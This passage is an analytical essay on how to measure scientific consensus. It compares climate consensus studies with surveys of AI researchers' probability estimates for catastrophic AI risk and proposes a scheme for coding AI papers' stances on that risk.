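The novelist Michael Crichton said at Caltech in 2003 that "if it's consensus, it isn't science". Philosophers have made more careful versions of the objection. As Miller recounts, John Stuart Mill thought that people need dissent to correct their mistakes and to justify their correct views, and Paul Feyerabend thought that science advances through a constant supply of rival theories.

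These are good reasons for a scientist not to settle a question by counting how many colleagues agree. But an outsider who can't assess the physics of carbon dioxide can still treat agreement among scientists who can as indirect evidence, just as a patient relies on several doctors. That evidence becomes weaker if scientists themselves start deferring to the consensus, because each additional scientist who agrees then adds little.

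Joint statements can also hide disagreement. Miller describes the historian and philosopher John Beatty's study of a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation. Leading geneticists signed the report despite major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists didn't present a united front, and they thought the public would cope badly with scientific uncertainty. An anonymous survey could have revealed the disagreement, because respondents wouldn't have needed to present a united front.

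### Vickers's 95 percent

The philosopher of science Peter Vickers goes further than Miller by proposing a numerical threshold. He considers a claim "future-proof", meaning that later research will not overturn it, if at least 95 percent of the relevant scientists would state it without hedging and call it an established scientific fact. The scientific community must also be large, international and diverse. He thinks communities meet this standard only when the evidence is massive. According to *What is future-proof science?*, no claim that met it has been overturned.

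This record is hard to check, because nobody polled scientists about most past theories. It is unclear whether 95 percent of doctors would have called the acid theory of ulcers an established fact. The rejection of continental drift seems to fail the test, since geologists in South Africa were more open to the idea than those in the United States and Britain. But someone who already knows which theories failed may find it easy to decide that they had never met the standard. Alai (2022) notes in *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science* that the proposal also conflicts with the common view that a consensus may have purely social causes.

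Vickers has since tried to make such polls routine. According to Coda Story, an early trial question about whether grass is green led to an argument over the meaning of colour and yielded almost worthless data. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), by Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, reports a survey that asked scientists how far they agreed that science has established "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. In June 2023 the team emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, usually through a colleague at the same institution. The survey took about ten seconds to complete. Within four weeks, 6,807 people (33.9 percent) had replied, and 93.2 percent of them agreed.

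That is below Vickers's own threshold, even though the claim is about as secure as any in medicine. Lack of expertise doesn't explain the shortfall, since 93.5 percent of physicists agreed. Vickers and colleagues suggest that some respondents think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, while others may have been careless or mischievous. "Strongly disagree" was the first option on the list, so careless respondents may have picked it by mistake. One respondent said that a virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. If a survey can lose several points in these ways, a result of 93 percent is compatible with almost complete acceptance, and the method isn't precise enough for a strict cutoff at 95 percent.

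The views of late respondents to the survey may indicate those of people who didn't reply. Agreement was 95.2 percent among the first 4,505 respondents, so it must have been about 89 percent among the 2,302 who replied in the second half of the survey. If those who never replied held the same views as the late respondents, about 91 percent of everyone invited would agree.

It is less clear whether an invitation from a colleague raises the response rate. Vickers personally emailed 1,176 astrobiologists in 2024 and 44.6 percent replied, but they may have been more interested because the question was about their own field. The network had grown to 80 institutions and about 50,000 researchers by January 2025, but Linköping University (2025) reported that the network was still looking for permanent funding.

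### Forecasts of unprecedented events

Scientists have observed human-caused warming and tested its mechanism. All three premises are weaker for a forecast of something that has never happened, such as the probability that AI causes human extinction.

Researchers can't demonstrate competence by pointing to earlier forecasts of the same kind of event. The absence of a catastrophe would also be weak evidence of whose forecast was better. If one expert had put the chance at 1 percent and another at 10 percent, it would favour the first by a factor of only 0.99 / 0.90, or 1.1. Forecasts of more ordinary events can test a person's general skill, but that skill may not carry over to forecasting catastrophes.

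When people have few observations, their judgments are less independent because they tend to rely on the same few arguments. If an assumption behind those arguments is wrong, most of the estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The evidence may also be too thin to separate true forecasts from false ones, even if the experts respond to it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a question underdetermined when everything that influences people's judgments, including all the evidence, could leave the true answer open. A group of any size can be wrong about such a question.

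Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, tested whether agreement goes with accuracy, using experts' numerical estimates that could later be compared with the true values. Agreement among the experts on a panel did not predict how well the panel performed. People usually convene such panels when good data are lacking, so the result is weak evidence about well-tested claims like human-caused warming, but it is a reason not to trust a forecast just because the experts' numbers are close together.

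A forecast can deserve confidence even if nothing like the event has happened before. Arrhenius's prediction had no modern precedent, but it rested on physics that others could check. Agreement about a catastrophe would similarly deserve more weight if researchers had tested the separate steps that lead to it. But if competent people's estimates range from near zero to above 50 percent, an outsider has little reason to be confident in any one of them, including the lowest.

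### Whether publishing the percentage helps

Even a sound consensus figure may not be worth publicising. In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Warren Pearce and colleagues argued that repeated efforts to show that scientists agree on a minimal claim, such as that humans cause warming, distract from harder questions about values and policy. They wanted experts to concentrate on matters that are really in dispute. In separate replies, John Cook and Naomi Oreskes defended communicating the consensus as a response to organised campaigns that had misled the public about it. Cook saw no need to choose between correcting that mistake and discussing policy.

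Part of this dispute is about how hearing the figure affects people's views. In a 2015 experiment, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that Americans who were told about the 97 percent raised their estimates of scientific agreement. The researchers called this a "gateway" to stronger beliefs about climate change and, through them, to support for action. Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, reanalysed the data in 2017 and objected that people who had seen the message hardly differed in their own beliefs or policy support from those who hadn't.

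The 27-country experiment by Većkalov and colleagues, with 10,527 participants, supports parts of both positions. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average person who saw it gave a higher estimate than about 68 percent of those who didn't. It shifted people's own beliefs about climate change by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations and had no direct effect on support for public action. Adding that 88 percent of scientists call climate change a crisis made no further difference.

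The message worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement, including those on the political right and those with less trust in climate scientists. That counts against the fear that it would polarise opinion. The figure therefore seems useful for correcting mistaken beliefs about how much scientists agree, but seeing it once does little to change what people think governments should do, which Pearce and colleagues considered the more urgent part of the debate.

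## What surveys of AI researchers show about catastrophic risk

Climate surveys report the share of scientists who accept a claim. Most surveys of AI researchers instead ask each person for the probability of a catastrophe and report the median, the middle answer when the answers are ranked. A median of 5 percent therefore doesn't mean that 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe. Comparing these results with climate surveys requires converting the probabilities into shares of researchers.

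### From a median to a share

For any threshold t:

Share agreeing = respondents who give a probability of at least t / respondents who answer the question

On a graph of this share against t, the curve falls to 50 percent at the median, and the area under the curve is the mean. A median gives little information about agreement, as three invented groups of 100 researchers show.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Give at least 1% | Give at least 50% |
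|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 say 5% | 5% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| 45 say 0%, 10 say 5%, 45 say 50% | 5% | 23% | 55% | 45% |
| 95 say 0%, 5 say 100% | 0% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first two groups have the same median, although the researchers in one all agree and those in the other are split into two camps. The last group is the only one in which 5 percent of researchers expect a catastrophe, and its median is zero.

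The best-known figures come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group. In October 2023 it emailed 20,066 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. Of the 18,459 whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15 percent) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* in October 2025. A preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gives more detail on the spread of answers.

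For one question, respondents had to assume that machines will someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5 percent, and the table shows several points on the distribution of answers for that outcome.

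| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | Share who gave at least this much |
|---|---|
| Anything above zero | 64% or more |
| 5% | 58% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 25% | 10% |

A journalist could use these answers to report accurately either that most AI researchers see at least a 5 percent chance of something as bad as extinction, or that nine in ten put the chance below 25 percent.

### Four wordings

Respondents also received one of three direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

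| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

At least half of those who answered each direct question therefore accept the earlier claim that the chance is 5 percent or more. On the question about AI advances in general, the median was 5 percent and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so the top quarter of answers must begin somewhere between 19 and 24 percent.

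The answers also break the implication rule, which says that an outcome must be at least as likely as any one way it could happen. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, yet the question about control got higher answers than the general one, by 3.2 points on average. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with medians of 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the one about control. Perhaps people find a catastrophe more likely when the question helps them picture it.

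The question format affects answers even more. Respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 9 percent on average when they divided 100 percent among five outcomes, but at about 17 percent across the three direct questions. They also gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same.

Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates about existential risks from AI. Estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question included examples of unlikely events. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the group's surveys, doubts that AI researchers who say 5 percent mean something tiny, because a person who thinks the chance is one in a million would enter 0 or 1. Her argument is convincing for the median, but the differences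 in answers between wordings are still a reason not to treat any one of these percentages as a precise measure of belief.

### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined to take part in the survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to the assumption that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Another researcher, van Erven, regretted taking part.

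The assumption Dietterich points to is in the question on long-run outcomes but not in the three direct questions. Those three produced higher estimates, so the assumption can't explain why the estimates were high.

In response to complaints about framing, Grace says that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have quit in protest. But that figure excludes people who never started the survey, such as Dietterich.

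### Who took part

Under the worst-case bounds applied earlier to Zimmerman's climate specialists, the share of all those invited who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance is between 6 and 91 percent. AI Impacts tried to limit non-response bias by paying respondents $50 and describing the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

Researchers who worry about extinction may still have been more eager to reply. To test this, Grace looked only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median probability for extinction or disempowerment was also 5 percent, so the worried researchers did not produce the overall median. But this result also makes the median less convincing as expert judgment, because people who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else.

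Researchers who find the subject absurd may have declined to take part, as Dietterich did. Grace estimates from a tiny informal poll that opinions of some kind might explain about 10 percent of refusals, though she thinks even that is unlikely. If all of those people would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled those who replied, 53 percent of everyone invited would still give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, just enough to keep the median at or above 5 percent.

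In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 5 percent. The share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2023, but answers to the direct questions hardly changed, so it is doubtful that researchers had become less worried. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked nearly the same question of researchers who had published at two of the same conferences and got a median of 2 percent. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in June 2026 it still described the results as "coming soon".

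### One greatest worry

A University College London survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict all this. In the summer of 2024, the team asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 written answers and gave each up to three codes from a list of 51.

| Worry | Share of answers |
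|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control (keeping AI in line with human values) | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The researchers concluded that AI scientists mostly see AI as a "normal technology". Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* answers "Our survey suggests not". That answer goes too far, because the question allowed only one worry per person. Someone who was very concerned about extinction but slightly more concerned about misinformation would not be counted in the 3.4 percent who named extinction.

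The 5 percent median and the 3.4 percent share are compatible because the median measures how likely people think an event is, while the share measures what comes to mind first. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and considered AI misinformation certain, the median would be 5 percent, but perhaps nobody would name extinction as their greatest worry.

The AI Impacts respondents, whose median estimate was 5 percent, also ranked misinformation above catastrophe, much as the London respondents did. When they rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, 86 percent chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals came seventh.

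Open questions also get different answers from closed ones. O'Donovan's team gave the same people a list of possible negative effects to tick, and the use of data without consent was among the three most common choices. In the written answers, only 4.0 percent mentioned privacy and 1.1 percent mentioned training data. People tick a problem on a list even if they wouldn't have thought of it first. The list came from a poll of the British public and didn't include extinction. If it had, probably far more than 3.4 percent would have ticked it.

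The ranking also depends on how the answers are grouped. Combining existential risk with alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI and unspecified fears about safety would give up to 12 percent, more than any single category in the table. But merging malicious use with misuse would give up to 20.5 percent. Under any grouping, few researchers named an AI catastrophe first, which is useful evidence about their priorities.

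### 4 percent or 7.6 percent

The two teams also disagree about the London survey's response rate. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent and compares that with 15 percent for its own survey. The table uses the number of emails sent as the denominator for both.

| Stage | O'Donovan | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 99,516 | 20,066 |
| Started | 7,595 (7.6%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |
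| Completed | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Analysed | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

The 7.6 percent response rate counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4 percent rate counts only those whose answers the team analysed. The 4 percent rate isn't comparable with AI Impacts' 15 percent, which includes people who answered only one question and leaves out addresses that failed. Measured by completed surveys, AI Impacts' response rate was about two and a half times as high, perhaps because it paid participants.

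Grace also complained that it was unclear how the London team had chosen its population. The 2026 paper explains that the team drew names at random from people who had written AI preprints posted between January 2020 and February 2024. This population is broader than the AI Impacts one because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. Some of the difference between the surveys may therefore reflect who was invited to respond.

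### Questions with a yes or no

A few surveys have asked AI researchers to agree or disagree with a statement, as climate surveys do. In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked 327 computational linguists, out of a target population of 6,323, whether it was "plausible" that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Thirty-six percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed, according to a summary by Grace and colleagues.

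This figure differs from an ordinary consensus figure because each respondent had to decide how likely something must be to count as plausible. The AI Impacts results give a rough idea of the threshold they used. On the 100-year question, 41 percent gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance. If the linguists held the same beliefs, "plausible" meant more than 10 percent to them, and probably well above that, since a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war need not end humanity. But the linguists may instead have been less worried. The word "plausible" doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which is a reason to ask for probabilities.

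O'Donovan's team describes an AAAI survey of 475 members, in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, and 77 percent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing general intelligence directly. Neither answer is an estimate of catastrophic risk. A researcher who gave the first answer could still expect a different method to produce dangerous AI, and one who gave the second could favour caution because of much smaller harms.

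In the London survey, 87 percent of researchers said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent said the risks are greater. Researchers can hold the majority view and still see a substantial chance of disaster. Among AI Impacts respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and classed 41 percent as ambivalent, meaning they saw both high risks and high benefits.

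Researchers can also assign a high probability to catastrophe without sympathizing with public alarm. In the AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of those who answered thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

### Support for slowing down

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. In O'Donovan's survey a year later, according to Tech Brew (2025), 29 percent agreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten disagreed.

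By the autumn of 2026, a survey had found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*.

The three surveys used different questions, so their results don't establish that support for a slowdown rose from 35 percent to over half, though it may well have. Someone who prefers the current speed in general could still want to slow the most advanced systems, and would count towards the 2026 majority but not the 35 percent. Support for a slowdown also isn't the same as belief in catastrophe.

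AI Impacts repeated one policy question in its surveys, which was whether society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The share of respondents who thought it should rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Most of that rise came before the release of ChatGPT.

### Who the experts are

Agreement rises with expertise in climate surveys, but for AI the relationship depends on the kind of expertise. In the AI Impacts survey, seniority made little difference to the estimates, while respondents who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very advanced AI gave somewhat higher probabilities than those who had not. They may have learned something the others had missed, or they may have thought about the subject because it already worried them.

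In 2022, Karger and colleagues compared forecasts from several kinds of expert, including superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. The table gives each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2% | 1.0–4.0% |
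| AI experts | 3% | 0.5–10% |
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14% |

The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. All the medians are lower than those from AI Impacts, at least partly because this question covered only literal extinction by 2100. Grace concedes that many of her respondents may have had something other than extinction in mind, since her direct questions also covered disempowerment.

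People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates, with a median of 25 percent in a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders in the field. They have probably spent more time on the question than anyone else, but many of them chose the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Few people would spend a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe they considered impossible, whereas a climate scientist can study clouds or ocean currents without first believing that humans are warming the planet. Counting only safety researchers as experts would therefore select for high estimates, but excluding them would leave out the people who know the arguments best.

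Superforecasters are selected for forecasting skill, but they earned their reputations on questions that resolved within a few years. Knowledge of AI doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on the institute's panel predicted that the best AI model would score 14 percent on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one version of the test, and the institute concluded that its experts were substantially underestimating progress.

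That error concerns what AI can do, and it doesn't show whether the same people underestimate or overestimate the risk of extinction. Someone who expects faster progress may also expect better safety methods. Surveys could make better use of experts by splitting the question into parts and asking each group about the part it knows best. Machine learning researchers could estimate how soon AI will be able to run a laboratory or a company without help. Safety researchers could estimate how often training leaves a system with goals its developers didn't intend, and security specialists could judge whether operators would be able to shut such a system down.

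## What coding the AI research literature would find

No published study appears to have coded AI papers by whether they accept or reject catastrophic AI risk, as Oreskes and Cook did for human-caused warming. Researchers have counted AI papers by topic, analysed authors' statements about social impact and reviewed the arguments over extinction. This work doesn't provide a consensus figure, but it indicates the problems in producing one.

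The closest work is *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which used a language model to record each paper's stance on the risks and remedies it discusses. The stances include "qualifies", for a conditional or mixed position, and "describes", for reporting a risk without taking a position. The model also had to quote one to three passages in support. The stance labels could separate a paper that warns of extinction from one that only mentions it. However, the model could add new risks to the list as it read, so the scheme doesn't test one fixed claim.

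### Counts of safety papers

Several projects have measured how much AI research is about safety. The table includes one by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research-data project at Georgetown University, described in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The other two are *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and a study by Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*

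| Count | Papers covered | Years | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| LessWrong post | 55,794 papers from three conferences | 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Silva | 69,290 papers from ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |

Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026 in the LessWrong count, and from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 in Silva's. The two counts agree closely for the years they both cover, but they classified many of the same papers using related language models and similar categories.

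The count depends heavily on how safety is defined. Silva looked up 1,882 papers that an earlier study had classed as safety research and found that only 27 percent met the new study's narrower definition. Most of the others were about the reliability of ordinary systems or had no safety focus.

Few safety papers deal directly with catastrophe. Silva counts 28 of the 2,182, across four topics: control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. This is probably too low, because it leaves out 113 papers on scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) and 37 on the theory of how advanced agents would behave. Adding those gives 178, or 8 percent. Silva's four topics account for 101 papers in the LessWrong count, which also covers 2026.

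These are all counts of topics, and a paper's topic doesn't reveal its position. A method for stopping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions is safety research whether or not its inventors fear extinction. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports that scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk would have been desirable, but that language models judged this poorly and human judgments were sometimes contradictory. Coding papers' positions on that risk could be just as difficult.

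Topic counts can also miss the places where authors give their opinions. Under the rules in ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, an otherwise unrelated article doesn't count as a safety article just because it includes a short impact assessment. That is sensible for measuring research effort, but researchers measuring consensus would want to read the assessment.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases in November 2023, added papers cited by or citing 11 influential ones, and selected 383 for review. They read these papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour by AI systems. Some papers in this last group directly discussed existential risk, mostly through theoretical arguments about superintelligent or malevolent systems.

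"AI Safety for Everyone", a review of 383 papers, concludes that AI safety covers far more than existential risk, and its sample supports this. But its search terms included "robust", which brings in many papers on noisy data, so the share of papers on each topic partly reflects the search. The review also doesn't show how many of the papers' authors believe that AI could cause extinction, because researchers writing about noisy data have no reason to mention it.

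### What authors wrote when asked about harm

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. If this statement doesn't mention harm, the omission is more informative than it would be in an abstract, because the conference had asked authors about harm.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of all papers, and 25 percent of theory papers, had statements that effectively opted out, for example "not applicable". Privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common subjects, but this finding comes from word counts, which don't distinguish the safety of a self-driving car from that of a superintelligence.

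*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) describes the themes its first author found in a sample of 300 broader impact statements. Bias came up in 24 percent, privacy in 19 percent, the environment in 10 percent and employment in 6 percent. No theme covered extinction or loss of control. The paper reported one theme found in only three statements, so catastrophic risk was probably very rare or absent in the sample.

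This is good evidence that few AI researchers connected their own work with catastrophe in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence of what they believed about AI in general, because the conference asked only about the effects of each paper. A researcher who proved a theorem about optimisation may fear advanced AI but see no link between it and the theorem. Ashurst and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have had an incentive to discuss only minor risks, or risks that didn't threaten their own interests.

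NeurIPS replaced the statements with a checklist in 2021. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, includes a recent version. The checklist's examples of possible harm include disinformation, surveillance, unfair decisions and breaches of privacy, but not loss of control. The paper's answer was that the work had no direct impact on society. A coder would have to classify that answer as taking no position on catastrophic risk.

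### One claim and seven levels

A study of positions would first need a claim, such as "AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control over the future." If an abstract gives a probability, raters could treat 5 percent or more as serious. The table adapts Cook's seven levels to this claim.

| Level | What the abstract does |
|---|---|
| 1. Explicit endorsement, with number | Puts the chance at 5 percent or more |
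| 2. Explicit endorsement, no number | States that the risk is serious |
| 3. Implicit endorsement | Gives the risk as a reason for the work without arguing that it is serious |
| 4a. No position | Does not mention the risk, or mentions it without judging it |
| 4b. Uncertain | States that nobody knows whether the risk is serious |
| 5. Implicit rejection | Reasons as if the risk were negligible |
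| 6. Explicit rejection, no number | States that the risk is not serious |
| 7. Explicit rejection, with number | Puts the chance below 5 percent |

Every level of this scale refers to the same claim, whereas Cook's scale mixed claims about "most" and "some" of the warming. But authors who write "serious" may have different probabilities in mind, and an author who means 1 percent would still be at level 2. The study would therefore also have to ask authors for a probability.

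### Which papers to read

The choice of corpus could decide the result. Nearly all AI papers are about matters such as image recognition or faster training, and their authors have no reason to mention extinction. Safety papers are more likely to take a position, but many of their authors chose the field because they were worried. Papers on AI's social impact would bring in more critics of that worry. In Silva's sample, 78 percent of abstracts on AI ethics mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of those on safety. (Catastrophic risk alone did not count as such a harm.)

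The safest approach is to report a separate result for each group. Silva's 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers are few enough to code in full, and raters could read a random sample of the other 62,882. If a sample of 3,000 contained no rejections, the full 62,882 would probably contain no more than about 63. That could still be more than all the rejections found elsewhere, so raters should also read every paper that mentions words such as "extinction" or "superintelligence". Philosophy and policy journals need a separate search, because much of the argument about existential risk appears there rather than at machine learning conferences.

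Leaving out preprints would exclude a large part of safety research, but including them would add work that no reviewer has checked and might count the same study twice when a conference later accepts it. Researchers could link the versions of each paper, count it once, and report separately the preprints that never reached a journal or conference. They could also compare the versions to test for bias in peer review. If authors often removed statements about catastrophe, or doubts about it, between the preprint and the published paper, that would be evidence that reviewers discouraged one side.

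Company reports are harder to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, an analysis of AI companies' publications, acknowledges that its biggest fault is counting every output equally. A short blog post and a long report on a new model would each count once, and a company could raise its share of the literature by publishing more posts. A report may also give the company's position rather than that of the employees who wrote it. These reports show what companies acknowledge in public, but they shouldn't be added to a count of scientists' papers.

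### Raters from both camps

Cook's raters all accepted human-caused warming. For AI, a team could recruit half its raters from people who put the chance of catastrophe above 10 percent and half from people who put it below 1 percent. Both groups would agree on the rules and practise on the same examples before the study began. Each abstract would then go to one rater from each group, with the authors' names hidden.

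The team should publish the ratings people gave before discussing them, and calculate the consensus figure separately for each camp. If one camp finds 97 percent and the other 70, the wording of the abstracts isn't clear enough to establish the level of consensus, and averaging the two figures would hide this. A language model could do the first screening, with people checking the papers it flags and a sample of the rest.

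Finally, the team would ask authors to rate their own papers on the same scale and, separately, to give their own probability of catastrophe. The self-ratings would test the raters' judgments. The probabilities are more important, because they would be the only direct evidence of what authors believe when their papers take no position.

### Four hard cases

Three real abstracts and one passage from the body of a paper show where raters would struggle.

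The abstract of *AI Safety for Everyone* warns that tying AI safety to existential risk could exclude some researchers and create resistance among people who "disagree with predictions of existential AI risks". It doesn't say whether those predictions are right, so it belongs at level 4a. The body of the paper says existential risks remain an important subject for research, but someone who read only the abstract's criticism of the existential framing might choose level 5.

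Silva objects, in the paper's abstract, that attention has moved from harms that currently affect the public to "threats framed as 'existential risks'". The wording suggests skepticism about existential risk, but the objection is about priorities. A person can think both that extinction is a real possibility and that researchers neglect racism, so this abstract is also level 4a.

The abstract by O’Donovan and colleagues is harder to code. It reports that few AI researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, which is a finding about researchers' opinions and not a position taken by the paper. But it also describes AI as much more "normal" than public debate suggests, and recommends working on risks of clear public concern "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Level 5 seems right, because the recommendation makes most sense if the speculative risks are small. A rater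 could still defend 4a, because the abstract only says which risks should come first.

The last case is a passage from *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes rules for how safety researchers should test and report their claims. The passage describes an essay in which Alex Flint argues from a few premises that advanced AI calls for precaution, and says he "compellingly argues that we must take AI risk seriously". It then offers the paper's rules as a response, "given the premises that drive urgency". The passage is at least level 3 but not clearly level 2, because taking a risk seriously can mean guarding against something unlikely.

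### Whether a remedy endorses the risk

The same problem arises for any paper on preventing loss of control. Oreskes could fairly safely count climate mitigation papers as accepting human-caused warming. The equivalent inference for AI is much weaker, because a precaution can be worthwhile even against an unlikely event. A project is worth its cost if:

p × f × L > c

A project to prevent a catastrophe is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than the project costs. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and would remove one millionth of the chance of a catastrophe that would cause a $10 trillion loss. It is worthwhile if that chance is above 1 percent. If the loss would be $1,000 trillion, the chance need only be above 0.01 percent. A researcher could therefore spend a career on preventing loss of control while rejecting the claim that the chance is 5 percent or more.

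There are also ordinary reasons to study how to make AI agents accept shutdown. A company that sells an agent for booking travel wants it to stop when the customer tells it to. The research would help with that, and the people doing it may never have thought about extinction.

A reasonable rule is to count a remedy as implicit endorsement only if the abstract gives catastrophe as a reason for the work. A paper on shutdown that mentions only product reliability would then be coded at level 4a. Many other safety papers would probably be coded the same way, since Silva found that 37 percent of safety abstracts describe no harm. Even under this rule, level 3 would include papers whose authors consider the risk small but worth reducing. The study should therefore report its result with and without the remedy papers, and use the authors' own probability estimates to check which result is closer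 to their views.

### From 2.9 to 97 percent

Suppose raters code 10,000 AI abstracts and find that 9,700 take no position on the claim, 270 implicitly endorse it, 20 explicitly endorse it and 10 explicitly reject it. These counts support very different headlines.

| Counted | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 290 explicit or implicit endorsements | All 10,000 abstracts | 2.9% |
| 290 explicit or implicit endorsements | 300 abstracts taking a position | 97% |
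| 20 explicit endorsements | 30 explicit positions | 67% |
| 9,990 abstracts that do not reject the claim | All 10,000 abstracts | 99.9% |

The last row uses Powell's rule from the climate debate. That rule would also give a figure of 97.1 percent for the opposite claim, that the risk is not serious.

The 97 percent for AI depends on the 270 implicit endorsements, most of which would probably be remedy papers. If half of them should have been rated 4a, the figure falls to 94 percent, and if all of them should have been, it falls to 67 percent. Cook's climate result doesn't depend on implicit ratings in the same way. Dropping all of them would still leave 986 explicit endorsements against 24 explicit rejections, or 98 percent.

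The 67 percent figure avoids that problem but is based on only 30 abstracts, so its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 81 percent. It also depends on how raters judge difficult abstracts, and would drop to 61 percent if they decided that three more critics had explicitly rejected the claim.

### Why so few doubters would appear

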